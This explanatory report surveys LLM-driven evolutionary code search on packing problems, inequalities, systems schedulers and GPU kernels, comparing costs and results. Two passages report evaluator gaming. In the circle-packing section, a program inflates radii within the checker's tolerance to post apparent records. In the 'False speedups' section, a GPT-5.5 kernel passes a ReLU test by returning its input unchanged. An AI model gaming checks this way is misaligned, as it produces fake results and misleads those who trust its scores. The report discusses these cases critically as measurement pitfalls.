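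- *r*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ 1 − *r*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ ≤ 1 − *r*ᵢ, which keeps each circle inside the square
- (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² + (*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)² ≥ (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ)², which stops any of the 325 pairs from overlapping

Five rows of five circles with radius 0.1 have radii that sum to 2.5. The gap between four neighboring circles has room for a 26th circle with a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.041, which brings the total to 2.541. The best packing before AlphaEvolve had a total of 2.634. AlphaEvolve first reached 2.635863 and later 2.635983. Its improvement over the human record was about a fiftieth of the human record's improvement over the simple grid.

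### Open frameworks with proprietary models

Asankhaya Sharma published OpenEvolve in 2025. Like FunSearch, it divides programs among islands, but it also keeps the best program for each combination of features, such as complexity, so an unusual program can survive with a mediocre score. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenEvolve nearly matched AlphaEvolve's circle packing in two stages. The model first looked for good layouts, then wrote a search program that could start from them.

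ShinkaEvolve, a framework from Sakana AI, tries to use fewer candidate programs. It rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones and adjusts how often it queries each model. With a mix of Claude and GPT models, it found a packing that scored 2.635983 in 150 generations. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* estimates the cost at about $12. An outside team had beaten AlphaEvolve's first packing within months, though not with open-weight models.

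The price has since fallen further. In *FrugalEvo*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve three times with GPT-5.6 Terra, on a budget of $2 per run. The scores averaged 2.6342, and the best was 2.635983. Their own system, FrugalEvo, uses a strong model to propose strategies and a cheaper one to write the code. It scored 2.635996 for $1.68 with two GPT-5.6 models, and 2.635990 for $0.55 with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

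Those last two scores look like new records, but they probably aren't better packings. AlphaEvolve's checker allows no overlap at all, while OpenEvolve's, as Wang and colleagues point out, allows up to 0.000001. A program can add half of that to every radius of a valid packing without breaking the looser rule, and the sum then rises by

26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013

This is the difference between 2.635983 and 2.635996. Chen and colleagues took the problem from OpenEvolve, and they say their program slightly increases the radii within the evaluator's tolerance.

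Open frameworks also do well on some of AlphaEvolve's other problems. *EvoX* (2026), run with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven problems within 100 iterations.

### Two simple baselines for $20

ShinkaEvolve has dozens of settings. To test whether such complexity helps, Gideoni, Risi and Gal compared it with two much simpler methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, a study from Oxford and Sakana AI. The first, random sampling, keeps the best of many independent attempts. The second, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs, adds three randomly chosen working ones and their scores to the next prompt, and repeats this for ten rounds before starting over.

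Each method could spend $20 per problem on queries to Gemini 2.5 models, and all three used the same prompts, which gave minimal mathematical advice. The nine problems came from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Arrows in the table show whether higher (↑) or lower (↓) scores are better.

| Problem | Numbers in a solution | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
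|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 3 | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points ↑ | 22 | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points ↓ | 32 | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 78 | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | no limit | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
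| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | no limit | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap ↓ | no limit | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | no limit | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | about 6,500 | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems, while ShinkaEvolve did so on three and random sampling on two. Sequential sampling succeeded on the four problems with the fewest numbers to choose. On the other five, where a solution can be a function with thousands of steps or a very large set, it didn't even reach the records people had set before AlphaEvolve.

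The baselines' clearest failure is on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, six coins fit around a seventh. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians had arranged 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve raised that to 593. Both baselines reached only 438. Gideoni and colleagues observe that models tend to write out a new arrangement instead of extending a known one. They also think AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more mathematical advice.

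Advice in the prompt can make a large difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, suggestions for varying the sizes of the circles and a recommendation to use a specific optimization routine. ShinkaEvolve reached its best packing in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with the minimal prompt. The standard prompt made the two baselines slightly worse, perhaps because it was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

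Reformulating a problem helped even more. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each must stay at or above zero beyond some distance from the origin, and the goal is to make the product of the two distances as small as possible. AlphaEvolve and the other three methods all improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, using functions built from four polynomial terms. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials, which made it numerically manageable to use eight terms. With this new formulation, the other three methods all reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The gain from the reformulation was about 20 times as large as the gain from the earlier searches.

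When every circle was limited to a radius of 0.1, all three methods ended at 2.514, because a better search can't get past a limit imposed by the problem's formulation.

The comparison between methods has some weaknesses. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem and, to save money, limited the model's reasoning to 1,024 tokens per program. But they tuned ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favor and had help from one of its developers, so careless use of ShinkaEvolve is unlikely to explain the baselines' good results.

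### Open frameworks with open-weight models

In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested an open framework of the same name on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, using the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B and, separately, Gemini 2.5 models. CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of the nine with Gemini, and on three of those five with Qwen: packing 26 circles, packing 32 circles, and placing 16 points in a plane.

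The Qwen version was also much cheaper on the 26-circle problem. It passed AlphaEvolve's first result after roughly 900 model calls, which cost about $6. The Gemini version needed only about 400 calls, but they cost around $35.

The choice of framework mattered more here than it did in the Oxford study. Assumpção and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with the same Qwen model and the same number of evaluations, three times each:

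| Framework, with Qwen3-Coder-30B | Average for 26 circles | Best for 26 circles |
|---|---|---|
| CodeEvolve | 2.6358 | 2.63598 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.5496 | 2.6245 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.4757 | 2.6155 |

In CodeEvolve's comparison, ShinkaEvolve's average is lower than the 2.5 of the plain five-by-five grid, but it averaged 2.631 with GPT-5.6 Terra in the FrugalEvo tests. A weaker model may depend more on the framework's guidance. However, CodeEvolve's developers ran their own comparison, and they know best how to configure their own system.

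CodeEvolve did poorly on both autocorrelation inequalities, with either model. Its best result on the second was 0.901, far from AlphaEvolve's later 0.961.

Peng and colleagues tested AgenticEvolve, the system in which the model runs its own experiments between evaluations, with three inexpensive models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It produced better programs than OpenEvolve with all three. But the tasks were bin packing, job scheduling and equation discovery, so the results don't show how well it would do on AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems.

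#### A new record with FunSearch's method

An academic group has used FunSearch's method and an open-weight model to set new records on a problem it chose itself. *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes* (Weindel and Heckel, 2025) looks for large sets of equally long bit strings that a receiver can still tell apart after some bits go missing. For example, if at most one bit is lost, 000 and 111 can be in the same set, because losing a bit turns 000 into 00 and 111 into 11. Adding 010 would break the set, since losing its middle bit also leaves 00.

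The researchers rebuilt FunSearch around StarCoder2-15B and added a step that discards programs that behave identically to earlier ones. As with cap sets, the evolved function determines the order in which a fixed program tries to add strings. For two missing bits, the search found larger sets than anyone had published for strings of length 12, 13 and 16.

That took much more computing than packing circles, where a typical run costs a few dollars. Each full search tested 400,000 functions and used about 3,500 GPU-hours, or roughly $7,000 at $2 an hour. The team ran 20 searches, some of which stopped early, so the whole project may have used over $100,000 of computing. A university with an existing cluster can afford this.

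### Training the model during the search

Some teams keep training an open-weight model while it searches. The model writes a batch of programs, the evaluator scores them, and the system adjusts the model's parameters so that it is more likely to write programs like the higher-scoring ones.

ThetaEvolve does this with an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues report that eight 80 GB A100 accelerators are enough. Each step produces 512 new programs. The system penalizes the model for repeating any program already in the database, since otherwise it could earn a good score by copying.

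On the 26-circle packing problem, ThetaEvolve reached 2.635983 under AlphaEvolve's strict rule. Its best program finds that packing in about 3 seconds, while ShinkaEvolve's takes about 75. Training made little difference to this result. Under the looser rule, the best score was 2.6359857 with training and 2.6359834 without it. Training helped more on a third autocorrelation inequality, where the best score improved from 1.5084 to 1.4930 (lower is better).

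The size of the model mattered more. Without training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored at most 2.249, even after more than 300,000 programs. Training raised its best score to 2.5225, still below the score of the grid with one extra circle.

#### Larger solutions

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* applied the same idea to problems with larger solutions. For each problem, its system, TTT-Discover, trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps of 512 programs, or 25,600 programs in total. The researchers estimate that a run costs about $500 on a commercial training service, or about two cents per program.

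Ordinary training would raise the model's average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent program. TTT-Discover therefore gives each program a weight proportional to exp(β*R*), where *R* is its score and β sets how strongly the training favors the best programs. FunSearch uses a similar exponential rule to draw programs from its database. TTT-Discover adjusts β during training, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one gives too little weight to small improvements later.

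One of its problems is Erdős' minimum overlap. Mathematicians split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two groups of equal size, subtract every member of the second group from every member of the first, and count how often the most common difference occurs. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, but {1, 4} and {2, 3} give no difference more than once. They want to know how small the count can be, as a fraction of *n*, when *n* is very large.

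The first autocorrelation inequality is a similar problem. The goal is to find a probability distribution on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 such that the sum of two numbers drawn independently from it has a density with the lowest possible peak. A uniform distribution gives a peak of 2, and AlphaEvolve found one that gives 1.50317. The second inequality concerns a different property of the same kind of sum.

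| Method | Model | Erdős' overlap ↓ | First inequality ↓ | Second inequality ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | none | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, best published | Gemini 2.0 | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| TTT-Discover | Qwen3-8B | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |
| Random sampling | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
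| OpenEvolve | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |

TTT-Discover beat AlphaEvolve on two of the three problems. On Erdős' problem, its improvement over AlphaEvolve was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's over the human record. Random sampling from gpt-oss-120b, without further training, also beat AlphaEvolve on that problem. OpenEvolve's scores probably understate what it can do, because its long prompts left too little room for many of the model's answers.

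Random sampling had failed on the same problem in the Oxford study, scoring 0.3811. The new runs had many more attempts, and the model could write about 16,000 tokens per program, compared with a reasoning limit of 1,024 tokens in the Oxford runs. Some of the Oxford failures may reflect the small budget rather than a limit of open methods. Results from $20 runs aren't enough to establish what open systems can do, though even $500 is not a large sum for a research group.

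### Methods without language models

Packing problems may not require a language model. Berthold and colleagues wrote down the constraints and gave them to two general-purpose optimization programs, the open-source SCIP and the commercial Xpress. A typical search took a little over four hours, with 5,000 seconds spent improving random starting layouts and 10,000 seconds looking for a better solution overall. They report improving some of AlphaEvolve's results shortly after Google published them, and they have since found new best packings for many other shapes. Their solutions obey the constraints with no tolerance for overlap.

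Language models often arrive at the same kind of method. Berthold and colleagues point out that OpenEvolve's circle-packing search ended up using SLSQP, a standard optimization routine in the free SciPy library. The best circle-packing programs from EvoX, FrugalEvo and TTT-Discover also use it. SLSQP moves and resizes the circles in small steps until no small change helps, so its result depends heavily on the starting layout. Much of the model's contribution is a good set of starting layouts. Success at packing circles is therefore weak evidence that a system could find an algorithm that needs a new idea.

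#### The 48-multiplication algorithm

AlphaEvolve's algorithm for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices is harder to match. The usual method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's method handles 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix can be split into four 2 × 2 blocks, and using his method both to combine the blocks and to multiply them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor, Google's earlier system, had reached 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found a method that works for complex numbers and takes 48.

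AlphaEvolve's algorithm is awkward for real matrices because it uses complex coefficients, and one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (June 2025), Dumas and Pernet transformed it into an algorithm with only rational coefficients and the same 48 multiplications. The new algorithm works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a version with better accuracy.

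Dumas and Pernet improved the result without a language-model search, but they needed AlphaEvolve's algorithm as a starting point, so they didn't reach 48 multiplications independently. The tests of open systems described above don't include matrix multiplication, so they don't show whether an open system would have found the algorithm.

### Knowing the score to beat

A team that knows a better solution exists can keep adjusting its prompts, settings and budget until it finds one, and then publish the configuration that worked. The $6 or $12 cost of a successful run excludes that preparation. Google's searches may have had hidden preparation too, but its researchers couldn't know in advance when to stop.

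Starting from the published solution is an even bigger advantage. ThetaEvolve got its best result on the first autocorrelation inequality, 1.50313, when Wang and colleagues gave it AlphaEvolve's solution to refine, and this slightly improved on that solution. When ThetaEvolve started from the simpler program that AlphaEvolve's researchers had published, it reached 1.5068, which beats the earlier human record but not AlphaEvolve's result.

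Memorized solutions can't explain every match. Gemini 2.5's training data ends in January 2025, four months before the AlphaEvolve announcement, so the Oxford baselines couldn't have copied AlphaEvolve's solutions. Even when a solution is in the training data, a model may not reproduce it. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the cap set problem with their own version of FunSearch. They warn that some of the models may have been trained on FunSearch's program for the 512-point cap set. Yet no model found a set with more than 448 points in its eight runs, at $0.50 to $20 each.

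Some open results also beat the published results that researchers could have used as targets. TTT-Discover started from random solutions and passed AlphaEvolve's scores on two problems, and Weindel and Heckel found codes larger than any previously published. Knowing a target doesn't show a researcher how to exceed it, so these results are much stronger evidence that open-weight models can make discoveries than another score of 2.635983 would be.

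AlphaEvolve also had human help in setting its records. Georgiev and colleagues describe a packing problem where it missed an idea that people would find obvious, and they conclude that people and AI often do best together. According to *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, AlphaEvolve's researchers suggested optimization methods for the first autocorrelation inequality, while TTT-Discover's researchers never intervened in the search.

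A published record can also be a poor target. Wang and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's evaluator for the third autocorrelation inequality measured only a curve's highest point, while the mathematical problem calls for its greatest distance from zero, above or below. A curve that ranged from −5 to 3 would have counted as 3 instead of 5. With the correct formula, AlphaEvolve's solution scores considerably worse than the published 1.4557, so a system that fails to match that number hasn't necessarily done worse than AlphaEvolve.

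The choice of problems is harder to correct for. Google's researchers had to discover which problems suit code evolution, while later teams can pick from the ones where it has already worked. Ellenberg and colleagues also tried two problems outside AlphaEvolve's list, and their models fell well short of the best known results on both. One was to choose as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Their best set had 96 points, while PatternBoost, another AI method, had found one with 110.

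## Have outsiders with small budgets or open models improved real computing systems?

Outsiders have found faster or cheaper algorithms for parts of real computing systems, often for less than $30 a run. Most of the gains were measured in simulators and benchmarks, and very few have documented savings in daily use. Most of the searches also used proprietary models, so they are stronger evidence that a search can succeed on a small inference budget than that it can succeed without a proprietary model.

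### Ten tasks from Berkeley

The broadest set of public tests comes from the University of California, Berkeley. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mainly used OpenEvolve to redesign algorithms for networks, databases and computing clusters. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to ten tasks and three open-source frameworks: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA. GEPA prompts the model to reflect on detailed test feedback and keeps programs that do best on particular test cases, even if their average score is mediocre.

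The researchers ran each framework with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3 Pro for 100 iterations, and repeated every run three times. The table compares the human design with the best average among the six combinations of framework and model. Arrows show whether higher or lower scores are better.

| Task | Human design | Best average | Framework and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing network measurements ↑ | 0.822 | 0.954 | OpenEvolve, Gemini 3 |
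| Moving data between clouds ↓ | 626 | 690 | GEPA, GPT-5 |
| Balancing load between experts ↑ | 0.127 | 0.134 | GEPA, GPT-5 |
| Placing AI models on GPUs ↑ | 21.9 | 26.3 | ShinkaEvolve, GPT-5 |
| Reordering tables for AI queries ↑ | 0.692 | 0.729 | OpenEvolve, Gemini 3 |
| Scheduling database transactions ↑ | 2,725 | 4,239 | OpenEvolve, GPT-5 |
| Spot instances, one region ↓ | 101.7 | 95.7 | GEPA, Gemini 3 |
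| Spot instances, several regions ↓ | 92.3 | 79.5 | GEPA, GPT-5 |
| Organizing teams of AI agents ↑ | 0.380 | 0.333 | OpenEvolve, GPT-5 |
| Controlling network congestion ↑ | 69.0 | 115.2 | OpenEvolve, Gemini 3 |

The best of the six combinations beat the human design on eight of the ten tasks, but picking the best after the fact makes the method look more reliable than it is. On the single-region spot task, for example, four of the six did worse on average than the published human policy. Some of the human designs were also weak. For scheduling transactions that are all known in advance, the researchers knew of no published solution, so they compared with a simple greedy rule.

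Most solutions took less than eight hours and $30 to find, according to SIGOPS's *Let the Barbarians In*, the team's summary for other systems researchers. At that price, running all six combinations three times, or 18 runs per task, would cost at most $540, which a university group can easily afford.

The price leaves out the time people spend on the prompt and the evaluator, which Cheng and colleagues put at a few hours to a few days. It also covers only part of a research project. In their survey of 31 PhD students, designing and evaluating algorithms took about 40% of research time, so even an instant search would leave the other 60%, which includes choosing the problem and building the test. In the design stage, MIT's Glia, which uses language models to design networked systems, matched an expert's two-week design in about two hours.

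SIGOPS also reports that the method works best when the change is confined to one component and the evaluator is reliable and quick. Problems that need hours of GPU time or large-scale training are still too expensive for the Berkeley team to search this way. That rules out many of the questions that matter most to a company training a large model.

### Reordering tables before a query

One of the simpler Berkeley tasks concerns databases that run a language model on every row of a table. The server can reuse earlier work when a prompt begins with the same text as the previous one, so grouping similar rows together and putting their shared values first saves computation.

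Finding the best order by brute force is hopeless. A table with *n* rows and *m* columns can be arranged in

*n*! × (*m*!)ⁿ

ways if each row may have its own column order. Three rows and two columns give 6 × 8 = 48 arrangements, but ten rows and five columns give about 2 × 10²⁷.

The published human-designed algorithm groups rows that share long, common values. It finds good orders but keeps recounting the same values. OpenEvolve, using 80% o3 and 20% Gemini 2.5 Pro, found a version that stores the counts and looks mainly at the previous row. This version reused about as much work as the human-designed algorithm and ran three times as fast. The search took an hour and cost less than $7.

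Only the reordering is three times as fast, so the overall gain is smaller. The language model still does about the same amount of work, and that work makes these queries expensive. A database owner saves a lot only if reordering took up a large part of the total time.

### Balancing the load between experts

The same distinction matters in Berkeley's best-known result, which improves how companies serve large language models. Many of these models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many small networks, called experts. The experts sit on different GPUs, so if one expert receives many more tokens than the others, its GPU falls behind while other GPUs wait.

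A load balancer rearranges the experts to even out the work. It first distributes groups of experts across machines, then makes extra copies of the most popular experts, and finally assigns all the copies to GPUs. It has to repeat this as demand changes, so it should also be fast.

The search began with a greedy balancer that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had published. It sorts the experts by load and assigns each one in turn to the least loaded GPU that still has a free slot. The evolved version also sorts the experts but assigns them in a zigzag, left to right across the GPUs, then right to left, and so on.

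Suppose six experts have loads of 10, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and two GPUs have three slots each:

| Method | GPU A | GPU B | Average load ÷ highest load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10 + 4 + 2 = 16 | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 | 15/16 ≈ 0.94 |
| Zigzag | 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 | 6 + 5 + 2 = 13 | 15/17 ≈ 0.88 |

The greedy method balances this example slightly better, but it must place the experts one at a time because each choice depends on the loads so far. With the zigzag, each placement depends only on the expert's position in the sorted list, so a computer can work out all the placements at once.

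#### What the 5x and 13x speedups measure

Cheng, Wang and colleagues, in *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, compared the evolved balancer with DeepSeek's and with an unpublished one from a frontier lab. All three achieved the same balance in a simulator, with an average GPU load 0.66 times the highest. They differed in how long they took to compute a new arrangement:

| Balancer | First study | Later study |
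|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open-source version | 540 ms | 693 ms |
| Frontier lab's version | 19.6 ms | 19.5 ms |
| Evolved version | 3.7 ms | 1.51 ms |

The reported speedups of 5x and 13x are relative to the frontier lab's version. The evolved version was more than 100 times as fast as DeepSeek's in both studies.

The search for the first version used Gemini 2.5 Flash for 80% of its queries and the even cheaper Flash Lite for the rest. It ran for up to 300 iterations, took about five hours and cost less than $10. Both models are proprietary, but Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available, so the 5x result didn't need a frontier model. It also didn't need a fleet or private workloads. The later study describes a 168-line simulator with workloads based on two public datasets.

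The later version came from ShinkaEvolve, in the study that used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its 13x speedup came from one very good program and isn't typical of a run. Average benchmark scores for the six combinations ranged from 0.118 to 0.134. The human design scored 0.127, and both ShinkaEvolve averages were below that.

The timings are real because the evaluator ran the code, but they measure only the balancer, not how many more tokens a server could produce. In a Hacker News discussion started by melissapan, the researcher who ran the search said that with DeepSeek's balancer, computing the arrangement took nearly half of the time needed for a complete rearrangement. Moving the experts' parameters between GPUs took the rest.

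Take 540 ms for each half as a rough illustration. The time for a complete rearrangement is then

- 540 + 540 = 1,080 ms with DeepSeek's balancer
- 19.6 + 540 ≈ 560 ms with the frontier lab's balancer
- 3.7 + 540 ≈ 544 ms with the evolved balancer

The evolved code would halve the total rearrangement time compared with DeepSeek's version, but cut it by only 3% compared with the frontier lab's. If a server stopped once a minute for a complete rearrangement, replacing DeepSeek's balancer would free about 0.9% of the server's time. The saving would be smaller if the server could keep working while the balancer ran. The researcher separately sped up the transfer of parameters, and says the total overhead became almost negligible.

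Commenters in the same discussion pointed out that a 2024 paper had already used a "snake pattern" for load balancing and reported a 4.2x speedup. The researcher replied that the two problems differ but that experienced engineers may know the trick. Cheng and colleagues also describe the search as rediscovering the zigzag. The result is still useful, because a known idea saves a company as much as a new one if its code doesn't already use it. But it is weak evidence that a low-budget search can invent something experts don't know.

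#### Whether vLLM adopted it

The researchers planned to add the evolved balancer to vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. Many companies would then have been running a balancer found by a $10 search. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion mentions a pull request, a formal proposal to change the code.

The evolved balancer was not the default in vLLM in July 2026. vLLM's source code at that time sorted the experts and gave each one to the least loaded GPU with room, using the kind of loop that the zigzag avoids. On December 1, 2026, the documentation still listed only one built-in policy and described its packing function in the same words. It isn't clear whether vLLM's developers declined the zigzag or used it for a while and replaced it. Companies can write their own policies, so some may use the zigzag privately.

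### Running jobs on spot instances

Berkeley's work on cloud computing comes closer to showing a direct saving, because its score is the cost of running a job. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at discounts of 60% to 90%, but can take them back at any time. A customer with a deadline has to decide when to use a spot instance, when to pay full price for a guaranteed machine and when to wait.

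The best published policy for a single region, Uniform Progress, tries to keep a job on a steady schedule. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) give the example of a job that needs 40 hours of computing within 60 hours. After 30 hours, the policy expects

30 × 40/60 = 20 hours of work

If the job has done only 18 hours of computing, the policy runs it immediately, at full price if no spot instance is available. But the job needs 22 more hours of computing and has 30 hours until its deadline, so it could wait and still finish on time.

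The evolved policy uses that spare time. It records how often spot instances have been available and how long they have lasted. If they have been common and are becoming more so, it waits longer for one. Near the deadline, it switches to a guaranteed machine and stays there unless spot instances have become stable again. This also avoids the delay of restarting a job on a machine that will soon disappear.

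GEPA found the policy with Gemini 3 Pro in about five hours for less than $30. In the simulator, the policy met every deadline and cost 6% less on average than Uniform Progress, with savings of up to 35% on individual records of spot availability. The evaluator used 30% of the records during the search, and the final figure covers the full set, so it may slightly overstate how well the policy would do on new data.

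For jobs that can move between regions, OpenEvolve and GPT-5 produced a policy that cost 17% less than the baseline. When a job isn't urgent, the policy checks other regions for cheap machines. Nobody had published a policy for this version of the problem, so the researchers used their own extension of Uniform Progress as the baseline, which tried the regions in a fixed rotation. A baseline that an expert had spent weeks on might have left less room for improvement.

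The averages in the Berkeley table are a little lower, but all six combinations of framework and model beat the multi-region baseline, by 12% to 14%. That consistency makes this result more convincing than the load-balancing one, where an average run about matched the human design. The figures of nearly 50% in the earlier Berkeley publications are less useful for estimating a typical saving, since Li and colleagues describe theirs as "up to" 48%.

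A small company that rents all its machines could use such a policy to save money on rent. It would first have to check that its jobs and regions resemble those in the simulator. The savings reported here were simulated, not measured on a customer's bill.

### Kernels from outside the largest labs

Kernels are easier to test than schedulers, because anyone can rent an accelerator and time the code on it. *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, a May 2025 post by Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, describes five kernels that a Stanford group produced while trying to generate training data. The group compared them with PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks, on an Nvidia L40S GPU:

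| Operation | Speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1.01x |
| Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | 1.12x |
| Convolution, common in image models | 1.80x |
| Convolution with two further steps | 2.90x |
| Layer normalization, which rescales numbers | 4.84x |

The gain was smallest for matrix multiplication, the operation that engineers have worked hardest to optimize. PyTorch also used 32-bit numbers, while the test accepted outputs within a tolerance of 0.01, so a kernel could use less precise arithmetic and still pass. And each kernel had to work for only one input size, whereas PyTorch's code handles many. A developer who needs that operation at that size can benefit, but a general library can't simply swap in the new kernel.

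#### Stronger results in 2026

TTT-Discover, the system that keeps training the open-weight gpt-oss-120b during a search, has produced one of the strongest kernel results from an open-weight model. Aigazine reports a running time of 1,161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human kernel. That makes it

1,371/1,161 ≈ 1.18

times as fast. This is much less than the factor of two in the headline of *TTT-Discover optimizes GPU kernels 2x faster than human experts*, but the baseline was the best human entry, which is far harder to beat than a standard library. The same article suggests using the method for code that runs constantly and rarely changes, so that a small gain can repay the $500 search.

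Berkeley's K-Search separates planning from coding. The model keeps a high-level plan, so the search can continue with a promising idea even if the first version of the code is slow. ADRS's *AI-Driven Research at Berkeley* reports that K-Search's kernels were on average 2.1 times as fast as those from earlier evolutionary searches, on four tasks using H100 and newer B200 accelerators. On a complex mixture-of-experts kernel, the advantage over OpenEvolve reached 14.3 times. These results show that K-Search is better than the earlier searches, but not that its kernels beat expert code by the same margin. K-Search did beat the human entries on TriMul, a task from a public kernel competition.

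*CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) reports a broader result. On November 11, 2026, the system's kernels ranked first on three public leaderboards of SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark of kernels for the B200. The system started without example kernels or official scores. It produced a correct kernel for all 235 problems, as verified by the benchmark's website, and its kernels were 4.4 times as fast as the reference code on the 209 problems with public leaderboards. Because the reference code is a common baseline rather than the best code an expert could write, the first-place rankings are better evidence than the 4.4x speedup of how the kernels compare with strong competitors.

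CompoundingKernel was a large search, with more than a thousand agents working at once. Dumoulin found that the rate of reliable measurements limited the search, rather than the number of agents. One change to how the system restarted its workers raised that rate 3.6-fold. Given equal time, the full system beat a version that used a fixed rule to choose what to try next on 35 of 38 problems, and it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. An outsider can buy more model queries almost instantly, but accurate timing needs accelerators that no other program is using.

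#### False speedups

A search for faster kernels can exploit gaps in the tests and produce one that gives wrong answers. *JustGoal* (2026) describes a kernel written by GPT-5.5 that seemed to be 374 times as fast as the original. It was supposed to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For the shapes used in the test, it returned its input unchanged. That output would be correct if the test data contained no negative numbers.

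An outsider can avoid the worst of this by testing more varied inputs, which takes care but very little money. Public leaderboards are a larger problem because they reward speed on known problems. A kernel can pass all their checks and still be unsuitable for a product that must handle other input shapes, other chips and unusual numbers.

#### Comparison with large companies

Large companies' kernel speedups look similar in size to outsiders' but are often measured against more demanding baselines. Google's MaxKernel averaged a 2.32x speedup, lower than CompoundingKernel's 4.4x, but Google started from code it was already using. It's impossible to tell which system is better without running both on the same problems.

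Academic groups can also use some of the same tools as companies. *JustGoal* reports that KDA, a kernel system from an MIT laboratory, and another system called AKO both run on Claude Code, Anthropic's proprietary coding agent. The MIT group therefore depends on a frontier company for its model but not for its search method. Nvidia's AVO uses an internal agent, so Nvidia controls the agent as well as the design of the chips.

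Smaller optimizations don't need data-center accelerators. SkyPilot had coding agents improve llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. The agents worked for about three hours on four rented cloud machines. They first read papers and competing projects, and found that the GPU versions combined some operations that the version for ordinary processors did not. The agents ran more than 30 experiments, and the five that succeeded together made text generation with a small model 15% faster on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers, and 5% faster on ARM processors.

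Outsiders could realistically take this approach. The agents applied known ideas to neglected code, and the experiment needed no private data. Any user of the improved program could benefit, though the 15% gain was for one small model in one setting and won't apply to every user.

### From benchmarks to production

Some companies other than the AI labs run searches on their own production code. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has an evolutionary optimizer called BitsEvolve. In *From hand-tuned Go to self-optimizing code*, its engineers Miretskiy, Nalla and colleagues say BitsEvolve grew out of an effort to reduce processor use in a few heavily used functions. Databricks, a data and AI company, describes a system it built to generate and validate kernels for running AI models in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026).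 Neither company is a frontier lab, but both have engineers and large deployment bases, so they are not small outsiders.

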